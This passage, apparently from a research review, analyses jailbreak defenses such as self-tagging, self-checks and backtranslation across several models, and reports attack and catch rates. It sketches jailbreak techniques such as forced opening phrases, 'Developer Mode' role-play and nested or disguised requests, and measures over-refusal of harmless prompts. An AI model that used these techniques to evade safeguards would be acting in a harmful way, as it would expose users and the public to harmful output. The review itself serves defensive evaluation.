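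Models don't reliably tag their own answers without training. The researchers first trained the models on 3,500 toxic and 3,500 non-toxic online comments, each with an explanation of why it was harmful or harmless. They then trained them on 447 harmful and 447 harmless questions with tagged answers. To get the harmful answers, they used a jailbreak that tells the model to start with "Absolutely! Here is". After the first stage alone, the models never added a tag, even when instructed to.

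The researchers put 200 harmful questions to two versions of Vicuna-7B, once in plain form and once with each of nine jailbreaks. After both stages, average attack success fell from 61.1% to 5.2% for the older version and from 57.8% to 7.15% for the newer one. These averages include the plain questions, and the older version answered 61.5% of those, so much of what the tags caught in that model was harmful output it would have produced without a jailbreak.

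A reminder before the answer did far less. When the researchers told the older Vicuna to be helpful, honest and harmless, it answered only 5.5% of the plain questions. But when the prompt also told it how to start its answer, it complied 89.5% of the time, compared with 93% without the reminder. Vicuna could evidently follow the instruction to avoid harm when no other instruction competed with it. This fits the account that dictating a model's opening words bypasses its safety training.

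There is some reason to think the tags reveal recognition that Vicuna already had. The second stage of training used only 894 examples, yet even without the first stage it cut attack success on the newer Vicuna from 57.8% to 18.85%. So few examples are unlikely to teach a model what harm is from scratch, and they may mostly have taught Vicuna to report a judgment it could already make. Vicuna also showed signs of recognition without this training. After a jailbreak led it to explain how to get into someone else's online accounts, it added that doing so without permission is illegal and unethical.

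But the tags are weaker evidence of latent recognition than an untrained model's judgment, because the training also changed what the model flagged. Adding the first stage, which used toxic comments, cut attack success on the newer Vicuna from 18.85% to 7.15%, so it improved or at least changed the model's judgments. The trained models also often let through answers on subjects that OpenAI's usage policies restricted but that aren't harmful in themselves, such as financial or health advice. When the researchers added training examples on these subjects, attack success on a test covering 13 restricted areas fell from 38.15% to 8.63% for the older Vicuna. Vicuna probably hadn't classed health advice as forbidden before this training, so the tags can reflect categories learned in training as well as ones the model already had.

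The tags don't need to mention harm. In one version, the model learned to write "cat" after harmful answers and "dog" after harmless ones, and attack success was 4.7%, slightly lower than with the ordinary tags. A fine-tuned model can attach any label to the distinction in its training data, and that distinction may include features other than harm. The harmful examples in the second stage were answers to a jailbreak, while the harmless ones came from a general collection of instructions and answers. The researchers removed the word "Absolutely" from the harmful answers and chose harmless questions that resembled the harmful ones, but the two groups may still have differed in style.

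*Self-Guard* includes a control that the output-only test of Vicuna and Llama 2 lacks. The researchers wrapped 200 harmless questions in AIM, one of the role-play jailbreaks, and measured how often the defended models refused. They report no significant increase in over-refusal. This makes it less likely that the tags respond to jailbreak wording alone, although AIM is only one of the nine attacks.

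The study also shows that a crude definition of success can distort the results. The original scoring counted every harmful question with a "harmless" tag as a successful attack. Three doctoral students then read the 143 responses counted as failures for the newer Vicuna, and most turned out to be harmless answers to harmful questions, so the tag was correct. The older Vicuna, for example, recommended empathy and listening to other people when asked how to make intolerant views more widely accepted.

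The catch-rate formula doesn't apply to these results because it assumes that the defense leaves the model's answers unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned the model that writes the answers, encouraging it to answer every question in detail and leave the safety decision to the tag, so its answers differed from the undefended model's.

### Estimating the gap from self-judgment

The output-only test in which Vicuna and Llama 2 judged their own answers comes closest to measuring the recognition-refusal gap. Neither model was trained for the check, and neither could see the attack while judging. The undefended rates are known, so the formula can be used. The catch rate was 95 out of 95 for Vicuna and 44 out of 45 for Llama 2. Taken at face value, the recognized-but-answered share was 95% of all suffix attacks on Vicuna and 44% on Llama 2. Llama 2's share was lower because it refused more than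 half of the attacks in the first place, which left fewer for the check to catch, not because it was worse at recognizing harm.

These figures apply to blunt requests from AdvBench and answers in plain English. *Self-Guard* leaves out attacks that use encryption or less common languages, because its researchers considered 7-billion-parameter models too weak in anything but their main language. Brown and colleagues tested only suffix attacks. Both studies therefore omit the attacks most likely to defeat recognition, so a high catch rate on the rest can't be generalized to all jailbreaks.

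Self-judgment could show what the model recognizes in the finished text, though not when it recognized the harm. Researchers could delete the opening sentence of each answer, where the model tends to repeat the request, and repeat the check. If Vicuna still caught nearly all of its harmful answers, it would have to be recognizing harm in the help itself. If it caught far fewer, the original result would mostly reflect how well it recognizes a harmful request stated without the jailbreak.

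## Experiments in which a model infers the request from the response

Unlike a self-check, backtranslation doesn't ask a model for a verdict on its own answer. The procedure of Wang and colleagues has six steps.

1. The target model answers the user's prompt.
2. Software searches this first answer for phrases typical of refusals. If it finds one, the user receives a fixed refusal message and the process ends.
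3. Otherwise, an inferring model reads the first answer, without the prompt, and guesses the request behind it.
4. The target model calculates how likely the first answer would be as a reply to the inferred request. If the fit is poor, the system drops the guess and sends the user the first answer.
5. The target model answers the inferred request.
6. Software searches this second answer for the same phrases. If it finds one, the user receives the refusal message. If not, the user receives the first answer unchanged.

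The refusal message is always the same, to avoid giving an attacker useful information. The user never sees the second answer, so the system can stop generating it after a few tokens, once it is clear whether the model is refusing. The main experiments don't use this shortcut.

### The likelihood filter

The inferring model sometimes produces a request that has little to do with the answer. The target might refuse that request even though the user's prompt was harmless. To filter out such guesses, the researchers calculate the average log-probability of the first *N* tokens of the first answer:

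*l* = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*Oᵢ* | *S′*, *O₁*, …, *Oᵢ₋₁*)

Here *Oᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the answer, *S′* is the inferred request, and *P* is the probability the target model assigns to that token given the inferred request and the preceding tokens. The researchers set *N* to 150 and discard the inferred request if *l* is −2.0 or lower. If the logarithms are natural, −2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token.

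This filter slightly weakens the defense. If the target would firmly refuse the inferred request, it gives a low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, which makes a correct guess look poor. Averaging over 150 tokens limits this effect. For example, if the first five tokens have a log-probability of −20 each and the other 145 have −0.5, the average is −1.15 and the guess passes. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma, where safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens. If safety training reached further into the answer, the filter might drop more correct guesses, and backtranslation would catch less even though the model was safer.

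Wang and colleagues could get these probabilities only for the open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, so they tested GPT-3.5 without the filter.

### Asking for the most harmful request

A model told to choose the most harmful of the possible requests does a little of the harm detection itself, because it has to judge which request is worse. *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant with a more neutral instruction, in which the inferring model lists three possible prompts and gives "a fair response without judgment". The example in that instruction is a list of tools for cutting down a stop sign. That text states the illegal purpose, so the model should identify it under either instruction. The choice of instruction matters more for a text that either a locksmith or a burglar might have requested, such as a description of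 how locks fail.

In the printed examples, a model could infer the request correctly from the opening of the response, without reading the plan that follows. The heist prompt told GPT-3.5-turbo to begin with "Sure, here is a plan to steal from [HIGH-VALUE TARGET]", and it did. The inferred request, "Steal from a high-value target", nearly copies that line. In a GCG example, Vicuna's answer opens by announcing a plan to steal from a charity's website, and the inferred request is to steal from a charity's website. (The original request didn't mention a website. The word came from the otherwise meaningless suffix.) These responses therefore restate the request, which also complicates the self-check results.

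### Detecting refusal with a word list

The software checks both answers against the same word list, with entries such as "illegal" and "Hello!", so the list affects the results in two ways.

If the first answer contains a listed phrase, the system blocks it before any model infers the request. In *Self-Guard*, a Vicuna model explained how to get into someone's online accounts and then added that this was illegal. This phrase filter would have blocked that answer, but GPT-4, which judged the undefended answers, could still have given it the top harm rating. The defense would then be credited with catching a harmful answer when the filter had only matched the word "illegal". Such a disclaimer may itself be a sign that the model recognized the harm, but the filter would also block a harmful answer that used the word without any disclaimer.

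The list can misclassify a confused second answer as a refusal. A model that receives an empty or garbled request may well reply "Hello!" and ask how it can help, and the greeting would make the reply count as a refusal. The likelihood filter should remove many such requests, but GPT-3.5 ran without it.

Phrase lists also misread replies that begin with an objection and then comply. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) needed yes-or-no decisions from language models and found so many of these replies that it changed its method to look for signs of compliance first. In backtranslation, this error raises both the catch rate and the number of harmless prompts blocked.

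Even so, phrase matching is better suited to detecting refusals than to judging whether a jailbreak has succeeded, where it agreed poorly with human experts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on this simpler task, using responses to 450 prompts from XSTest, a set designed to expose over-refusal. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. Those responses were not answers to jailbreaks, and the phrase list may not be the one used for backtranslation, so the error rate in backtranslation could be different.

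A list of refusal phrases also needs updating as models change. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was 0–4%. If a list relies on apologies, the measured catch rate can fall even if the model refuses just as often.

*PandaGuard* (2025), a framework for testing jailbreak attacks and defenses, includes a later version of backtranslation with a shorter list of refusal phrases. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.back_translate* (Floyed, 2024) searches the first answer only for "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "I apologize", so it doesn't match "I can't help with that". For the second answer it adds "I do not have the information", which counts a statement of ignorance as a refusal. It also uses the inferring model instead of the target to calculate the likelihood.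 A catch rate from this version would therefore not measure quite the same thing as one from the original, even with the same target and attacks.

### Results against fixed attacks

The main experiments used 50 AdvBench requests, and Vicuna-13B inferred the request in every case. An answer counted as harmful only if GPT-4 rated it 10 out of 10, except under PAP, where the researchers used a different rule.

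The strength of the attacks varied between models. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, the researchers ran a separate GCG search for each request. For GPT-3.5 they could only reuse suffixes found on open models, and almost all of these attacks failed even when the model had no defense. They also transferred AutoDAN's prompts to GPT-3.5, using an older version of the model. For PAP they used prompts its inventors had already released. PAIR could attack each model directly, with Vicuna-13B writing and revising the prompts.

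The table shows defense success rates with no defense, with backtranslation, and with the response check, in which the target rates the harmfulness of its own answer. The catch rates are calculated from these figures.

| Attack | Target | No defense | Backtranslation | Catch rate, backtranslation | Response check | Catch rate, response check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
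| GCG | Llama 2 | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | Vicuna | 8% | 98% | 98% | 30% | 24% |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 88% | 81% | 66% | 47% |
| PAIR | Llama 2 | 64% | 98% | 94% | 82% | 50% |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 8% | 94% | 93% | 32% | 26% |
| AutoDAN | GPT-3.5 (older version) | 64% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 89% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 40% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 4% | 96% | 96% | 12% | 8% |
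| PAP | GPT-3.5 | 8% | 70% | 67% | 30% | 24% |

Some of these percentages come from very few attacks. GPT-3.5 answered only three of the 50 GCG prompts, so its catch rates of 100% and 0% are weak evidence. Backtranslation stopped 26 of 32 successful PAIR attacks on GPT-3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 93%. The Vicuna results are more reliable because Vicuna answered 46 to 48 of the prompts for each attack. Backtranslation stopped 45 of the 46 successful GCG attacks on Vicuna.

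Backtranslation also scored above 90% on Vicuna against each of ten ready-made templates, most of them role-plays. All of these attacks were fixed in advance, and the defense does worse when PAIR attacks the defended system.

Backtranslation was least effective against persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP). These prompts give the model a respectable reason for the request, and the answer may keep the tone of that reason, which would make a harmful request harder to infer. This is a guess, and the different judging rule may explain part of the lower score.

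### How much the answer contributes

Paraphrasing is a useful comparison because it doesn't use the target model's response. In this defense, GPT-3.5 rewords the user's prompt before the target sees it. Paraphrasing alone raised Vicuna's defense success rate against GCG from 8% to 84%, so most of the benefit against suffixes comes from removing the suffix. A GCG prompt contains the clean request word for word, followed by the suffix, and backtranslation gives the target something very like that request.

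Against AutoDAN, paraphrasing reached only 30% on Vicuna, compared with 96% for backtranslation. In the printed example, the prompt tells Vicuna at length that it is in an unrestricted "Developer Mode", then asks for a social media post encouraging drunk driving or drug use. The paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the instructions, and Vicuna writes the post. Backtranslation begins from the post, which leaves out nearly all the role-play. This is better evidence for the competing-objectives account of jailbreaks than the suffix result, because it suggests that the instructions in the prompt, and not just their exact wording, kept Vicuna from refusing.

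### Rating an answer and refusing a request

Vicuna's scores for recognizing harm depended heavily on the test. It stopped 98% of the successful GCG attacks by refusing the inferred request, but only 24% by rating its own answer. For AutoDAN, the figures were 96% and 8%. The ratings alone would suggest that Vicuna usually can't recognize the harm in what it has written.

The low score comes partly from the strict threshold for calling an answer harmful. Llama 2 and Vicuna rated most benign answers as unethical too, so the system had to treat only the most extreme ratings as harmful to avoid blocking most ordinary conversations. With that threshold, it also let through most harmful answers when it used Vicuna's ratings. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms, so the 24% reflects how poorly Vicuna's ratings separated harmful answers from harmless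 ones.

Wang and colleagues call the response check unworkable on Llama 2 and Vicuna, and they caption their results as figures for GPT-3.5 alone, but the table includes all three models. They also describe the answer quality on Llama 2 and Vicuna as "vacuous", yet the scores they report are close to those without a defense. Perhaps the text is based on an earlier threshold and the table on a later one. In any case, the figures for Llama 2 don't look like a failure. Using Llama 2's ratings, the check caught every successful GCG and AutoDAN attack, matching or slightly beating backtranslation, but only half of the PAIR attacks.

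The study attributes backtranslation's advantage to refusal being a more natural task than rating. But the comparison also changes the text being judged. In the response check, the model rates a long answer, while in backtranslation it refuses or accepts a short request. Vicuna might do better with backtranslation because refusing is easier than rating, or because a short, blunt request is easier to assess than a long answer. Asking Vicuna to rate the inferred requests from 1 to 10 would help separate these explanations. *AutoDefense* (2024) uses a similar design, in which one or more models infer the intention and the original prompt from the answer, and a judge then gives an explicit verdict based on that analysis.

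Brown and colleagues' results suggest that Vicuna can judge harm explicitly. When they asked the smaller Vicuna-7B to classify answers as simply safe or unsafe, it flagged all of its unrefused answers to GCG attacks, with few false alarms. The two studies counted harmful answers differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain the gap between 100% and 24%. Vicuna probably judges poorly on a ten-point scale. The response check is therefore weak evidence that Vicuna doesn't recognize harm, and methods other than backtranslation can reveal that it does.

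### Changing the model that infers the request

If the inferring model recognizes harm better than the target does, a successful defense may reflect the inferring model's ability. The researchers tested this on Vicuna by having three models infer the request.

| Inferring model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Answer quality on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 92% | 92% | 6.44 |
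| Llama 2 | 98% | 94% | 96% | 6.08 |
| Vicuna | 98% | 94% | 92% | 6.44 |

The first three columns of figures are defense success rates. (The main results give 96% for Vicuna against AutoDAN, not the 92% shown here, and the study doesn't explain the two-prompt difference.) Vicuna did about as well with its own guesses as with those of the other two models. Guesses from GPT-3.5, which had more safety training, led to slightly lower scores. Vicuna evidently doesn't need a more safety-conscious model to interpret its answers. When Vicuna both writes the answer and guesses the request, the result is evidence about a single model, as in a self-check.

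The test covers only one target. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were the targets, Vicuna inferred every request. Vicuna probably didn't recognize harm that those models couldn't, since its makers paid little attention to safety. But GPT-3.5 might not have inferred the same requests by itself, so the 81% catch rate for GPT-3.5 against PAIR measures the two models together.

Wang and colleagues conclude that which model infers the request has little effect on safety or quality. That holds for the catch rates, but less so for quality, which drops from 6.44 to 6.08 when Llama 2 infers the request. This may be because Llama 2, a cautious model, more often infers a harmful request from a harmless answer.

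### The cost to harmless users

The quality scores come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 harmless prompts, with GPT-4 rating each answer from 1 to 10. Without a defense, Vicuna averages 6.79. Backtranslation lowers this to 5.95 without the likelihood filter and to 6.44 with it. The unfiltered score is almost the same as that of SmoothLLM (5.96), a defense that sends the target several randomly corrupted copies of the prompt. Raising the filter's threshold from −2.0 to −1.0 does not improve quality further.

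Backtranslation either passes an answer on unchanged or replaces it with a refusal, so any real loss of quality in these averages is concentrated in the harmless prompts it refuses. If GPT-4 gives each refusal the lowest rating of 1, refusing one typical prompt lowers Vicuna's average by about 0.07. The fall of 0.35 with the filter then corresponds to about five refused prompts out of 80, or 6%, and the fall of 0.84 without it corresponds to about twelve, or 15%. With Llama 2 as the inferring model, about ten prompts would be refused even with the filter. Random variation in the answers and ratings could change these estimates by a prompt or more.

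By the same reasoning, Vicuna's response check refused about one harmless prompt. Subtracting each method's false-alarm rate from its catch rate on GCG attacks leaves about 92 percentage points for backtranslation and 23 for the response check. Backtranslation is therefore better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its advantage doesn't come only from refusing more often.

The other targets' scores fall less. GPT-3.5 falls from 8.85 to 8.64 without any filter, equivalent to about two refusals, and Llama 2 falls from 7.39 to 7.33, or about one. The defense also uses more computing time, since the inferring model must read the answer and the target must start a second one.

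MT-Bench is an easy test for false alarms because its general-purpose prompts rarely come near a dangerous subject. The filter removes only guesses that don't fit the answer, so a harmful guess can get through if it fits. If a locksmith asks why certain locks fail, "How do I break into a house with this lock?" may match the answer well. The filter would then keep that guess, the target would probably refuse it, and the locksmith would get no answer. JailbreakBench's benign requests, which match its harmful ones by topic, would measure this problem better.

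### What it means that the target refuses

Training can teach a model to refuse without judging harm. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained models on 256 harmful queries containing words such as "kill", "shoot" and "steal". For each model, they chose one of five such words and added an explicit refusal statement only to the responses to queries containing that word. The other responses gave only an explanation. On harmless queries that used the same words, each model complied less often when the query contained the word paired with refusal statements in its training, while its behavior on other queries hardly changed.

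In the backtranslation examples, both inferred requests for theft begin with "Steal". GPT-3.5 and Vicuna may have refused them because they recognized a plan to rob someone, or because safety training had tied refusal to that word. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) finds that safety training can tie refusal even to harmless wording. The researchers removed the openly harmful words from safety-training examples and kept the rest of each sentence. In the models' internal representations, harmless queries that the models refused were closer to this remaining text than those they answered were.

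There is also good evidence that refusal usually depends on whether a request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and alarming wording separately. A Qwen model refused all the harmful requests, with or without alarming wording. It refused 59% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming and 8% of those that didn't. In another test, where the model refused less overall, removing the trigger words from harmful requests lowered refusals only from 66% to 59%, and the model refused 12% of alarming but harmless requests. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Vicuna refused 45 out of 46 times. But the Qwen model refused most of the alarming but harmless requests in the first test, so it is unsafe to treat any single refusal as a judgment of harm, especially when the inferring model has been told to look for the most harmful request.

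A failure to refuse is also ambiguous. In their work on how models separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues removed the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction. Llama 3 then refused 58.9% of harmful instructions, down from 96.0%. The instructions were the same, so a model can stop refusing for reasons unrelated to their content.

For backtranslation to stop an attack, the inferring model must guess a harmful request, the guess must pass the filter, and the target must refuse it. The filter can't explain the six PAIR attacks that GPT-3.5 missed, because GPT-3.5 ran without one. GPT-3.5 is also unlikely to have accepted a clean harmful request, since it refused nearly all of the clean requests in the test by Zou and colleagues. Vicuna most likely inferred something innocent or vague from the answer. GPT-3.5 might have refused the original clean request in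 all six cases, so the 81% catch rate may underestimate its ability to recognize plainly stated harm.

The successes, too, can establish only how a model responds to a plainly stated request. When Vicuna answers a GCG prompt and then refuses the inferred request, the attack has bypassed a refusal that Vicuna could still give. Sending Vicuna the original request without the suffix would have shown much the same thing. Backtranslation also shows that the harmful answer retained enough of the request for a model to reconstruct it, which may not be true if the attacker has the model reply in code. We can't tell from either result whether Vicuna recognized the harm when the prompt included the suffix.

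## Independent comparisons on later models and attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested backtranslation and a self-check on two newer open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to compare them with their own detection method. They applied seven attacks to all 520 AdvBench requests, about ten times as many as Wang and colleagues used. In their version of backtranslation, the target model also infers the request. The original study mostly used Vicuna for that step, so the newer test is a cleaner measure of what a single model can recognize.

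AutoDAN and PAIR were also among the attacks in the original study. The other five are new here:

- IFSJ fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, along with the special markers that normally divide a chat into turns.
- ReNeLLM rewrites the request and nests it inside another task, such as completing a table.
- DRA disguises the request and gets the model to reconstruct it while answering.
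- REDA presents the harmful material as part of an effort to prevent harm.
- AutoDAN-Turbo uses language models to build up a library of attack strategies and write prompts from it.

All seven attacks use fixed prompts. The researchers wrote the PAIR prompts against Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak, and then reused them on Qwen. This probably explains why nearly half of them failed on Qwen even without a defense. The researchers used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to identify harmful answers.

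The table gives defense success rates, with the catch rates calculated from them in parentheses.

| Attack | Qwen, no defense | Qwen, backtranslation | Qwen, self-check | Mistral, no defense | Mistral, backtranslation | Mistral, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 14.0% | 95.0% (94%) | 80.6% (77%) | 11.5% | 77.7% (75%) | 94.8% (94%) |
| IFSJ | 93.8% | 97.3% (56%) | 95.2% (22%) | 3.3% | 76.7% (76%) | 90.8% (90%) |
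| PAIR | 49.0% | 88.7% (78%) | 85.8% (72%) | 32.9% | 83.8% (76%) | 96.5% (95%) |
| REDA | 7.1% | 86.5% (85%) | 100% (100%) | 7.1% | 82.7% (81%) | 100% (100%) |
| ReNeLLM | 20.4% | 76.3% (70%) | 70.4% (63%) | 0.8% | 71.2% (71%) | 84.0% (84%) |
| DRA | 5.6% | 66.9% (65%) | 41.3% (38%) | 15.6% | 59.4% (52%) | 93.7% (93%) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 26.7% | 87.9% (83%) | 87.7% (83%) | 15.2% | 73.8% (69%) | 95.4% (95%) |
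| All seven | 31.0% | 85.5% (79%) | 80.1% (71%) | 12.3% | 75.1% (72%) | 93.6% (93%) |

Backtranslation did better than the self-check on Qwen but much worse on Mistral. It caught 94% of the AutoDAN attacks that Qwen answered, about the same as in the original study. Most of the attacks it missed on Qwen came from ReNeLLM and DRA, which that study didn't include.

Defense success varied widely around the averages. With Qwen's self-check, it ranged from 41.3% against DRA to 100% against REDA. Sampling error on 520 prompts is only about four percentage points, although AdvBench's many near-duplicates make the true error somewhat larger. The perfect scores against REDA may be due more to the attack than to the models. If REDA's answers describe the harmful material as something to guard against, the checker may recognize the harm from that description.

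Of the seven attacks, IFSJ produced the lowest catch rates on Qwen. The model stopped 93.8% of these prompts unaided, leaving about 32 harmful answers. The self-check caught seven of these and backtranslation caught 18. The researchers also tested HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Qwen stopped 86.2% of these unaided, and the self-check caught only a quarter of the rest. When a model that usually refuses does answer, it may have failed to recognize the harm. Llama Guard may also have wrongly labeled some of these answers harmful.

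The exact rates depend on the judge. For three of the attacks on Qwen, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate a subset of the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. Without a defense, answers to AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 4.61. If 26.7% of them had been harmless, as Llama Guard judged, the average could have been at most about 3.9. Unless the subset left out harmless answers, GPT-4.1 rated as harmful many answers that Llama Guard judged harmless. But the two judges rank the defenses similarly. Against DRA, the average rating fell from 4.89 to 2.47 with backtranslation and only to 3.42 with the self-check. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, the two defenses performed almost equally.

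### Why the ranking reverses on Mistral

Qwen gave safe responses to 99.6% of the clean AdvBench requests, but Mistral did so for only 44.4%. This difference should matter more for backtranslation than for a self-check. Even if backtranslation recovers the clean request perfectly, Mistral will answer it more than half the time. A self-check only requires the model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and Mistral flagged 93% of the harmful answers it gave under attack.

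Weak refusal can't be the whole explanation, though. If the inferred requests were worded like those in AdvBench, backtranslation should have caught at most about 44% of the attacks that Mistral answered, but it caught 72%. It also caught 84% of the clean requests that Mistral had answered, even though an accurately inferred request would be one that Mistral had just complied with.

There are two likely reasons. The instruction to give the most harmful possible request may produce blunter wording than the original, and Mistral may refuse only the blunter version. Some of Mistral's apparent refusals may also be harmful answers that the phrase list misclassified because they contained a word such as "illegal".

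Both defenses raised Mistral's defense success rate to 91.3% on clean requests, and backtranslation fell behind only on jailbreaks. An answer in the form of a story or a half-filled table may lead to a milder inferred request, which Qwen would refuse but Mistral would answer. Researchers could test this by sending Mistral's inferred requests to Qwen.

Mistral's results show that a model can be poor at refusing and still good at judging harm. In 81% of all attacks, Mistral answered and then recognized the harm in the self-check, compared with 49% for Qwen. Much of this gap is unrelated to jailbreaks, since Mistral also answered and then flagged 47% of the requests without a jailbreak, compared with 0.2% for Qwen, which answered almost none of them.

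### False alarms on Qwen and Mistral

To measure how much the defenses reduce helpfulness for harmless users, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate responses to 800 ordinary instructions from the JustEval benchmark. With the self-check, average helpfulness fell from 4.74 to 4.51 out of 5 on Qwen and from 4.50 to 4.20 on Mistral. If we again assume that each refusal got the lowest rating of 1, these drops mean the self-check refused about 6% of the instructions on Qwen and 9% on Mistral. The same calculation gives about 5% and 12% for backtranslation.

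| Model | Discrimination, backtranslation | Discrimination, self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 points | 65 points |
| Mistral-7B | 60 points | 84 points |

Subtracting these estimates from the catch rates leaves the ranking on each model unchanged. Mistral's self-check isn't winning by flagging everything.

Backtranslation also lowered Mistral's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.49 to 0.44, while the self-check lowered it only to 0.48. Strangely, backtranslation seems to have refused about one in ten of the problems that Mistral had solved.

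XSTest is a harder test because its 250 harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a request for the best way to steal a car in a video game. With backtranslation, Qwen refused 37 of the prompts (15%) and Mistral refused 57 (23%). The models might have refused a few of these anyway, but probably not many. With the researchers' own method at its most lenient setting, Qwen refused 10 prompts and Mistral refused two.

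Backtranslation was also the slower defense. On Qwen, it added 6.3 seconds per JustEval instruction, more than doubling the response time, while the self-check added 1.6 seconds.

### Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and GLM-4

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues tested backtranslation, but not the self-check, on three more models. They used a smaller set of harmful requests, MaliciousInstruct, and four of the seven attacks: AutoDAN-Turbo, DRA, ReNeLLM and REDA. The table averages defense success rates over the four attacks.

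| Target | No defense | Backtranslation | Catch rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3% | 74.8% | 72% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 73.8% | 70% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.0% | 68.0% | 60% | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19.3% | 51.8% | 40% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% | 48.5% | 18% | 6% |

Llama 3.1 stopped the most attacks on its own and gained the least from backtranslation. It answered 71 of every 100 REDA attacks, and backtranslation caught only six of those 71. How often a model refuses attacks on its own is therefore a poor guide to how well backtranslation will work on it. The researchers don't explain the result, but details of the procedure suggest at least three possible causes.

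The phrase list may have missed Llama's refusals. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for openings that a model is more likely to produce after a harmful prompt than after a harmless one. For Llama 3.1 they found "I can't", "I can't help" and "I can't assist", which a list with only "I cannot" would miss.

Llama may also have refused to write out a harmful request as its guess. When that happens, Floyed's code for the *PandaGuard* version of the defense sends the target an empty request, which gives it nothing to refuse. Such refusals didn't seem to be a problem in the original study, where Llama 2 inferred requests for Vicuna with good results.

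Finally, the likelihood filter may have thrown out correct guesses. This would happen if Llama's safety training affects an answer well beyond its first few words.

Each of these causes would lower the catch rate without making Llama any worse at recognizing harm. They would also make the defense intervene less often on harmless prompts, which fits Llama's low refusal rate on XSTest. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about what Llama 3.1 can recognize.

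The researchers put more effort into tuning their own method than the defenses they compared it with. They trained it on about 900 labelled examples and used a validation set to choose a setting for each model. They ran backtranslation from its official code and the self-check from another group's toolkit, and they describe no tuning of either. This doesn't much affect the comparison between backtranslation and the self-check, but both might have caught more attacks with similar tuning.

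### Backtranslation on larger models

Yang and colleagues tested how well backtranslation identifies harmful prompts, using eight open models, including different sizes from three families. They used more than 7,300 prompts from five datasets, only one of which focuses on jailbreaks. For comparison, they also asked each model directly whether a prompt was unsafe. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100.

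| Model | Direct question about the prompt | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.7 | 68.9 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9 | 66.7 |

When asked directly, all eight models did about equally well. Backtranslation scored lower on every model, and its scores varied much more between models. Model size had no consistent effect on the backtranslation score, which fell with size in the Llama 3.1 family and rose in the Qwen3 family. In Qwen2.5, it rose slightly and then dropped by almost 20 points at 72 billion parameters.

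A check that flagged every prompt would score 67 on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so backtranslation's 45.7 on Qwen2.5-72B suggests that it missed many of the prompts labelled harmful. Not all of these misses were dangerous, because the datasets label the prompt, while backtranslation works from the answer. If a user writes something hateful and the model gives a harmless reply, backtranslation has nothing to block, but this still counts as a miss. Qwen2.5-72B may simply have given more harmless replies to harmful prompts.

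The scores also count prompts that the model refuses immediately as successes for the defense. This helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B had the best backtranslation score in this study and the worst catch rate in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Most of the prompts here had no jailbreak wording, so Llama could refuse many of them before the backtranslation step.

As in the other comparison, the new method had a tuning advantage. Yang and colleagues searched for the best openings for each model and filtered them by hand, but kept backtranslation's original prompts and settings. They treat the direct question as the limit of what each model can recognize, but their own method slightly exceeds it on three models, so the direct question gives only a rough estimate of that limit.

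They also estimated the gap without using either defense. They asked models whether harmful prompts from a content-moderation dataset were unsafe, then let the same models answer the prompts normally and had an automated evaluator judge the answers. In their two printed examples, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-8B, about 5% of the harmful prompts were ones the model called unsafe but answered harmfully. The models recognized the harm in these cases from the prompt alone, without seeing their own answers. This rate is far below Mistral's 47% on clean AdvBench requests, although the models, prompts and judges all differ.

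Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested neither self-checking nor backtranslation, but they measured how refusal changes with size in undefended models. They ran seven attacks on six Qwen3 models. The defense success rate was 52.6% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, fell to 44.6% at 1.7 billion, and then rose steadily to 80.0% at 32 billion. The share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the models refused fell from 21.6% to 2.0%. Larger Qwen3 models are evidently better at refusing the right prompts, which leaves a later check with fewer attacks to catch, but we don't know whether it would catch a larger share of them. Size didn't help against every attack, since the smallest model stopped 32% of the ReNeLLM prompts and the largest stopped 30%.

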